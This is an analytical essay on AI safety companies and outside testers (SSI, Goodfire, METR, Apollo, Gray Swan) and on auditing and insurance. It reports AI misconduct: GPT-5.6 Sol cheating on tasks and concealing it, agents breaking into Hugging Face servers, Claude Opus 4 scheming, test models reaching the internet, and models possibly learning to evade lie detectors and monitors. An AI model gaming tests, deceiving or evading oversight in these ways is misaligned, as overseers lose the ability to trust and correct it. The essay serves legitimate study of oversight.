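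If this idea is true, SSI would not have to trade safety against progress. But reliable generalisation could also help a system pursue a bad goal more competently, just as a person who understands other people's values well could use that understanding to care for them or to swindle them. Sutskever himself said that questions about the effects of much better generalisation could not yet be answered.

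Sutskever also wanted to aim for an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient and might understand others through the same machinery it uses to understand itself. Patel objected that AIs could eventually far outnumber humans, so an AI that counted all sentient beings equally might give humans very little weight. Sutskever accepted that his goal might not be the best one. He added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it.

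In the same interview, Sutskever predicted that other developers' methods would go some distance "and then peter out". A year later there is no sign of this, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster than before. He thought a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. If rivals reach superintelligence first with their current methods, SSI's caution about its own product will protect people only to the extent that those rivals adopt its ideas.

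### The money and Nvidia's investment

| Date | Amount | Valuation of SSI | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and others |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Led by Greenoaks |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

The forecasting company FutureSearch lists these rounds in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), and they add up to the $8 billion. Some reports give a lower figure. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), for example, puts it at more than $7 billion. The companies never published the size of Nvidia's investment. The Reuters reporter Deepa Seetharaman attributed the $5 billion figure to a person briefed on the deal.

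SSI said it would use Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months because its research had reached the point of being "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The tone was different in the summer of 2025, when Gross left and Sutskever wrote to the team and investors that "we have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do" (SSI, 2025, *Updates*).

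Nvidia has commercial reasons for the deal that have little to do with safety. Google's cloud division agreed in April 2025 to sell SSI access to Google's AI chips, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025). *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Nvidia has pulled a prominent laboratory away from a competitor's hardware. SSI will probably spend much of the $5 billion on Nvidia's chips, so part of the investment would return to Nvidia as sales.

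Nvidia saw SSI's work before it paid, but this may give outsiders only limited reassurance about safety. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had obtained "rare access" to the company's closely guarded research. Seetharaman reports that the deal came together within weeks, and a chipmaker would mostly want to know whether the research would get better with more chips. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia had credited SSI with significant research milestones, but Nvidia's announcement mentions no milestones and gives no safety test results.

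Sutskever told Patel that Meta tried to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and that he refused. Gross then went to Meta, and Sutskever said nobody else from SSI did. Sutskever's refusal, like Dario Amodei's refusal to merge Anthropic with OpenAI, is better evidence of a wish for independence than of caution.

### The model that did not appear

In the summer of 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company would launch a model in August. On August 26 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that the launch could come by early the following week. The article also included speculation by people outside the company that the model would update its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) while reading a document, which would fit Sutskever's interest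 in systems that keep learning.

No model launched in August, and FutureSearch found that none had appeared by November 25. A separate FutureSearch forecast, *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), found that SSI had not released a product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months of existence. The two forecasts put the chance of any release or announcement before 2027 at 3% and 5%. They also give a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

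The missed date is weak evidence that SSI is free of launch pressure, because nobody at the company had promised a model in August. Globes also reported an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, SSI is less insulated from such pressure than its founding statement suggested.

### The case for secrecy

Outsiders can judge SSI's safety work only from a few web pages, a press release and some interviews. SSI has published no safety framework or evaluation results. California's law requires a published framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so SSI, which has no revenue, is exempt from that duty. A company without customers could therefore train an extremely powerful model under less public scrutiny than a competitor with a successful chatbot.

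SSI's secrecy has a reasonable defence. If Sutskever has found a way to make models generalise much better, publishing it would give every developer stronger models, including those with no plan for controlling them. Even releasing such a model without explaining the method could set off a race. Sutskever told Patel that rivals who saw it wouldn't know how to build it, but they would know "that something different is possible" and would start working it out.

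Secrecy also protects SSI's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell which motive matters more. Both are reasons to withhold methods that make models more capable. But SSI could still disclose who can halt a training run and what it would do if a model tried to deceive its developers, because competitors would learn nothing about generalisation from that information.

SSI could also show sensitive work to outsiders without publishing it, as it did for Nvidia. A third-party tester or a government institute could review the research in confidence and publish a short opinion on whether the safety work is real. SSI hasn't announced any such arrangement.

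### Thinking Machines Lab: a spinout with ordinary products

Murati started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with many former OpenAI colleagues. Investors gave it $2 billion when it was five months old and had no products, according to The Information. The round valued it at about $12 billion. 余 writes that Nvidia later made a deal with the company that combined money and computing power, like its deal with SSI.

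Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, appeared in October 2025. It lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. For example, a law firm might send Tinker 5,000 contracts that its lawyers have annotated, along with a short program that describes how to train. Thinking Machines then runs the training on its own chips. To save money, Tinker leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The firm can download those weights and use the customised model elsewhere.

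Customers pay for a model that does their work better, which in this comparison's terms is mostly reliability. Fine-tuning also carries a safety risk. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals somewhat, so a customer such as a law firm might make its model less safe without meaning to. Any company that sells fine-tuning has to decide whom to serve and whether to check the fine-tuned model before the customer downloads it.

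Thinking Machines promised at its launch to prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, to share good safety practices with the industry, and to help outside alignment researchers by releasing code, data and model specifications. These aims are sensible, but they include no threshold at which the company would stop, and nobody could easily show that it had broken them.

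In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab researchers gave an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times, on settings that should have produced the same answer every time, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the servers grouped requests into batches of different sizes, which slightly changed the order of the arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. This work is useful to people who train models and to those who test them, since a failure is hard to investigate if testers can't reproduce it.

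John Schulman, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder of OpenAI, worked with researchers connected to Anthropic on a study closer to alignment. The researchers wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, such as being helpful to a business and being fair to its customers. They gave the requests to twelve leading models and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' answers differed substantially. Many of these cases pointed to gaps or contradictions in the written rules that developers train their models to follow. A developer could use the results to fix its rules. Outsiders can also read how the researchers got the results, which SSI does not offer for its own work.

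Staff turnover at Thinking Machines Lab is some evidence of the company's purpose. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025. In January 2026, two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, an early team member. People who had left OpenAI because they considered it reckless would be unlikely to return so soon. Founders leave large developers for many reasons, including ownership, research freedom and disagreements with the boss, and most of these are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Investors and journalists sometimes treat "former OpenAI leader" as a safety credential anyway, perhaps because Anthropic's founders did leave partly over safety.

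### How Goodfire sells interpretability

Goodfire sells tools and research that let customers look inside existing models, rather than trying to build the most capable model itself. Turning a model's internal activity into something a customer will pay for takes several steps.

When a language model processes a message, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each of its layers updates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Engineers first save these lists, called activations, while the model processes millions of passages. This requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model such as Claude over the internet can't do it.

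Single numbers in the list rarely mean anything by themselves. A number might be high for French text, legal citations and recipes alike. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that stand for one concept. A common method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation *x* as a combination of a few features out of many thousands:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

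*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Here *f* lists how strongly each feature is present, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrices *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the constants *b*ₑ and *b*_d are learned in training, and *x̂* is the attempt to rebuild the original activation. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The left-hand term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the other penalizes using many features at once. A larger λ gives a simpler description that leaves more out. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, which is tentative until they test it on new text. For example, if feature 8,112 is strongly active on "14 Elm Street" and "Flat 3, Rose Court", they might call it "home address".

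A detector can then simply multiply each feature's value by a weight, add up the results and raise an alarm if the total is high enough. If "home address" has a value of 3.0 and a weight of 0.8, and "fictional character" has a value of 2.0 and a weight of −0.9, the total is 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. With an alarm threshold of 1, the detector lets through Sherlock Holmes's address but stops a customer's. The detector needs almost no extra computation because the model has already processed the text.

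Engineers can also change a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a feature's pattern in the activations while the model runs. This is less dependable, because strengthening a "politeness" pattern may also make the model agree with false statements, and pushing any pattern too far tends to produce nonsense.

### A detector in use at Rakuten

Goodfire's clearest commercial example is a detector for private information that it built with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and described in 2025. Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses and similar details in messages to its AI assistant. It couldn't train the detector on customers' private messages, so the engineers used invented messages for training and real ones for testing.

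They compared the detector with simply asking the same small model whether a message contained private information. The detector had an F1 score of 96%, against 51% for the prompted model. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and is high only when both are high. The model's activations apparently contained information that the model didn't use well when it answered the question directly.

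The prompted model was a weak baseline, since a much larger one would do better. But running a large model on every message would be expensive, and sending private messages to another company to check them for private information would be awkward.

Customers would still need to test the detector on their own traffic. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains private information, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. The same detector would look excellent in a test where half the messages contained private information.

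### Training against the detector

Goodfire also wants to use what it finds inside models to change how they are trained. *Features as Rewards*, a 2026 paper by its researchers, applies this to hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. Detectors read the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B and pick out claims that the model seems unsure of. Training then rewards the model for withdrawing or correcting such claims. The resulting model's scores on standard tests held up, and when run together with the detectors, it was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. The 58% figure therefore measures the whole system, not just the newly trained model.

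Many safety researchers are wary of this kind of training. A detector is useful because the model hasn't been trained to avoid setting it off. If developers reward a model for not setting off a lie detector, the model may learn to lie less, or to lie in ways the detector misses, and the readings would look the same in both cases. Penalising a model's written reasoning carries the same risk, but making internal detectors unreliable would be worse, because they are supposed to work when a model's words can't be trusted.

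Goodfire replies that the danger depends on how the training is done. In the hallucination work, the detectors run on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text, so the model in training can't gain by changing its activations to hide uncertainty. Goodfire also argues that developers already train models by trial and error, using rewards they poorly understand, and that knowing what a model is learning should make training more deliberate.

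Using a frozen copy addresses the most direct version of the objection. But a model could still learn to phrase false claims in ways the copy fails to detect, so developers would need another way to check the results. They can check for hallucinations by looking up facts, such as the length of a river, but they may have no comparable way to check whether a model is hiding its aims. Success with false statements therefore justifies more research, but it is weak support for training a frontier model against its only deception detector.

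### Goodfire and Anthropic's change of priorities

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors are interested partly because its work has scientific uses. Models trained on DNA or medical data may have learned things that biologists don't know, and Goodfire helps laboratories find them. A drug company would pay for that help even if it had no interest in AI safety.

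On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest in the field, was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text were working better and becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

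The change supports Goodfire's commercial bet in one way. If the best-known team in the field now thinks partial tools are worth building, customers have less reason to see them as a poor substitute for a complete explanation. A detector for private information, for example, doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model.

Anthropic's experience is less encouraging for Goodfire's larger promise, which is to understand models well enough to design them deliberately. Anthropic has found even the understanding very hard, despite having more computing power and unrestricted access to some of the world's best models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also build monitors for their own models, so Goodfire's natural customers are businesses that run open-weight models and laboratories with scientific models of their own. That could be a good market, but it will mostly exclude the models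 most likely to cause a catastrophe unless their developers give Goodfire access.

### What a customer or an investor can check

| | SSI | Thinking Machines Lab | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a customer can test | Nothing, as it has no product | The models it trains with Tinker | A detector's errors on the customer's own data |
| What outside researchers can examine | Interviews and announcements | Published experiments and code | Published methods and results, many on open-weight models |
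| What an investor can look at | The founders' record, and research shown in private | Sales, research and staff turnover | Contracts, and whether detectors beat cheaper methods |
| Evidence about preventing catastrophe | None in public | A little, from research on models' rules | Indirect, since the tests mostly concern ordinary failures |

The company with the largest safety promise offers the least that can be checked. This is partly because it promises to prevent catastrophes, and no one can count prevented catastrophes the way Rakuten can count the addresses a detector missed last week.

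That explains the lack of proof better than it explains the lack of any evidence. A prospective investor in SSI could ask for the results of tests in which its systems had a reason to deceive, for the names of the people who can stop a training run, and whether anyone without a financial interest in the company has reviewed either. An investor in Thinking Machines could ask how many fine-tuned models the company checks for lost safeguards before customers download them. A Goodfire customer has a simpler test, which is to run the detector alongside its existing method for a month and compare the mistakes.

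## METR, Apollo Research and other outside testers

Customers can check some safety tools themselves, as when a Rakuten engineer counts the addresses a detector missed, but they can't find out whether a frontier model would deceive its testers. Outside testers try to find that out for everyone. They test models before release, check whether a developer's evidence supports its own risk report, and attack the systems developers use to monitor their AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has done all three and publishes the terms it worked under.

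### An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, done under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without its usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, so it could send them tasks but not inspect their weights or training. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not say how long it had for the evaluation, but it had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR 2026).

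METR's best-known test measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

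GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
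| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR disclosed this. A developer's own tests are useful evidence, but METR had few ways to notice if OpenAI's scores were wrong.

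METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, and OpenAI detected such incidents and told METR about them, so METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice something worse too. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. The reasoning is sound, but it means a customer can't treat a clean result as a pass. The following month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

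OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

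### More access, more redactions

When METR tests Anthropic's models before release, it similarly drafts a summary, which Anthropic can edit before METR signs off on the final text. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Timing is another weakness, as METR's (2026) summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, gave observations from September 23 about an early snapshot of the model.

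METR can learn more by reviewing the risk reports Anthropic writes about itself. In May 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion (METR, 2026). Outsiders would find it hard to judge a tester's independence if it never published such findings.

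Three of METR's publications from 2026 show how access and control over the text have changed.

| METR's work | What METR saw | The developer's power over the text | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it | Nothing that METR considered a problem |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | Minor wording, with no redactions |
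| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the October review relatively lightweight. The November assessment was much deeper, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees eleven weeks from mid-August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work, spent on a company with thousands of employees.

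METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

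Readers can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says the redactions are meant to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a good reason, since a description of how AI accelerates research might help a competitor do the same. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary. METR did get the right, which it lacked under the veto, to say what kind of evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it.

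METR also used its access to dispute one of Anthropic's safety judgments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A second opinion is most useful on judgments like this, because a developer has an obvious interest in concluding that it hasn't crossed a threshold yet.

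### Who pays the testers

METR is funded by donations and reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute. It has never taken money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from the developers and can't test an unreleased model without an invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. METR did three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese open-weight models, which it could test without an invitation.

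A developer therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but it can stop inviting METR in. Dismissals like those at OpenAI may also make employees less willing to talk to METR.

Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in studying whether models scheme against their developers. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, arguing that demand for its work was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised a seed round led by the venture capital firm 50Y to pay for a product team, while philanthropy continues to fund its governance work and some of its research.

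Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve a second seat for a mission director. Mission directors would still hold only a third of the seats, so the other directors could outvote them.

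Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents and is meant to catch dangerous behaviour before it causes an incident. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that some tools can be profitable and also make much more capable systems safer, if improving them for customers also improves safety at the frontier. Apollo says in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that researchers develop monitors, then improve them based on what happens when customers use them.

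But selling a monitor gives Apollo a financial interest in finding flaws in other monitors. In September 2026 Apollo attacked OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent Codex, found vulnerabilities and began working with OpenAI to fix them, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. The vulnerabilities may all be real, but Apollo stands to profit from publicising them, because businesses that read about them might reasonably decide to buy Watcher. Apollo has published norms on conflicts of interest and keeps the product team separate from research, though both belong to the same company and answer to the same investors.

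In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published the advice in its safety report on the model and released a later version. This is good evidence that Apollo was willing to criticise a developer, although Anthropic chose whether and how to publish the criticism.

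Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a more conventional business that raised $80 million in 2025. It tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks and works with developers on defences. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity tests with Irregular as its testing partner. Anthropic halted all such tests the day it found transcripts suggesting internet access, and planned tighter controls on outside testing environments, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Irregular began its own investigation. It has useful technical knowledge of what happened, but also a commercial interest in who is blamed.

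Gray Swan, founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, runs public contests in which people win prizes for making AI systems misbehave. In a 2025 contest, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to hijack AI agents, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3%, succeeded. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan also sells software that automates such attacks and a guardrail that blocks them. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so any work Gray Swan does for OpenAI needs a clear separation between his two roles.

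| Tester | Who pays | Can the tested company restrict publication? | Does the tester sell remedies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a small contract with the EU | Yes, for non-public information | No |
| Apollo Research | Developers, customers, investors and philanthropists | Yes, where it controls the access or the report | Yes, Watcher |
| Irregular | Mostly developers, and investors | Yes, under a normal commercial contract | Yes, work on defences |
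| Gray Swan | Developers, other businesses, contest sponsors and investors | Yes for private tests, less so for public contests | Yes, a guardrail |

Testers that also sell remedies can be useful. A firm that has broken into many systems probably knows how to protect the next one, and a developer wants its faults fixed as well as listed. But selling a product also gives the firm a reason to find the faults that the product fixes, and to report afterwards that it worked.

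### Lessons from rating agencies and accountants

AI testers use young methods and have clients who prefer a particular answer. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have had a similar combination of problems. Since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid for the ratings, and an agency that is too strict can lose business to a more generous one. The American government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The payment system doesn't explain every mistake, because the agencies also used poor models and underestimated how far house prices could fall.

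A developer could get a good report even from honest testers if it can choose which report to publish. Suppose that each tester has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the developer privately hires three testers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault is:

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

The developer then publishes the favourable report. Requiring developers to disclose every test they commission would remove this advantage, even if no one became more honest.

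Financial auditing shows the limits of rules against conflicts of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to their audit clients, required lead audit partners to rotate, and created a public body to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, however, and none of these rules apply to AI testers.

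*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects how truthfully they report. It describes a field experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI testing would be harder to reform this way, because a second auditor can check a pollution reading against the correct value, but two competent testers can disagree about whether a model is scheming.

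### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, applies some of these lessons to AI. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and more than 30 other researchers contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that Brundage also launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute at the same time to promote outside audits and develop standards for them. The institute does not plan to do the audits itself.

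Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole developer, not just one model. They would interview staff and get secure access to confidential material about models, training, security and internal decisions. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that uses some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 2, auditors get more access, examine the organisation more broadly and verify more of the company's statements themselves. Levels 3 and 4 rely even less on the company's honesty. At level 4, auditors would verify its claims continuously and could catch a company actively trying to deceive them. The paper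 recommends level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

On independence, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between auditing and developer jobs. Standard contract terms would limit a developer's influence over an audit's scope and conclusions. Auditors would publish their findings, redacting only where necessary, and update them when the systems change.

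METR had access closer to level 2 than level 1 for its November assessment, but the assessment addressed one question and lasted eleven weeks. METR discloses its funding and terms and takes no fees. No frontier developer has a continuous outside audit of all its safety practices, no common contract applies across the industry, and nobody inspects the testers. California requires large developers to say how far they used third-party evaluators, but a developer can comply by saying that it used none.

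Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI developers don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers can report good alignment scores, but training may have taught the models to game those tests, so even an audit with excellent access could certify a result that means little. The assurance levels describe how well auditors can check a claim, but someone still has to show that it is the right claim to check. Cotra wants developers to make the evidence itself public, which is hard to reconcile with the redactions Anthropic required.

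### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

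The main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they can see problems earlier. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator might read training logs in March for a model released in June. She could ask why someone had switched off a monitor, or compare a risk report with engineers' messages to each other. METR had reached the same conclusion in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could not tell from outside whether models were behaving better or just getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring.

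Evaluators can also attack a developer's monitoring. One METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and found more. Both exercises gave the developers specific faults to fix, which most evaluations of finished models don't.

Embedded evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions, and the developer can end the arrangement. Giving more people access also creates more opportunities for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

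Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial test. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. That may be a tiny part of Accenture's revenue, but it resembles the arrangement that Congress banned for accountants after Enron.

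### Insurance as a reason to measure honestly

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries to make the tester pay for mistakes. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, who used to run operations at METR. It combines a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with a certificate and insurance.

AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor checks a business's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent, so the standard goes further than certifying how a company manages its AI. Testers might try to make a customer-service agent reveal another person's order, promise a refund that doesn't exist or obey an instruction hidden in a web page. The certificate lasts a year and requires new tests at least every quarter, because a change to the underlying model can invalidate earlier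 results. Certifying ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that obtained insurance for its agents in early 2026, involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million for losses that agents cause, for example through false answers, leaked data or copyright infringement. The exclusions depend on each customer's contract, but liability insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing and faults that the customer knew about and hid, and it pays only up to the policy's limit. Businesses have had more reason to want separate cover since January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An ordinary liability policy may no longer pay for an agent's mistakes.

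Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overestimate it. If an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the expected annual loss is $20,000. An insurer that charges $12,000 a year because its tests were too easy will lose an average of $8,000 a year, before its other costs. The classic example of an insurer with this incentive is the Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, which inspected the boilers it insured because it paid when they exploded. A rating agency or a hired tester may instead collect the same fee whether it was right or wrong.

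A certifier's incentive to test carefully depends on its share of the losses. If one company tests an agent and another pays the claims, the tester can earn its fee even if it tests carelessly, so a buyer should ask who would bear the losses. An insurer also has little reason to test for harms its policy doesn't cover.

### Too few claims and too large a catastrophe

Critics of AI insurance object that insurers don't yet have enough data on losses to calculate a price. If an insurer covers 100 similar agents for a year and receives no claims, it can be 95% confident only that each agent's yearly chance of a claim is below about 3%. For a loss of $1 million, the fair yearly price per agent, before the insurer's costs, could be anything from almost nothing to $30,000. By the time the insurer has ten years of data, its customers will be using different models.

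Insurers have covered new technologies before, including satellites and computer networks, by starting with low limits and changing their prices every year. Frequent tests can partly replace a history of claims. But agents are also hard to insure because many of them run on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 businesses each pay $30,000 for cover, and a faulty update to a shared model causes half of them to lose $1 million each. The insurer has collected $30 million and owes $500 million. Fire insurers avoid this by not covering every house on one street, but an AI insurer may struggle to find enough customers whose agents run on different models.

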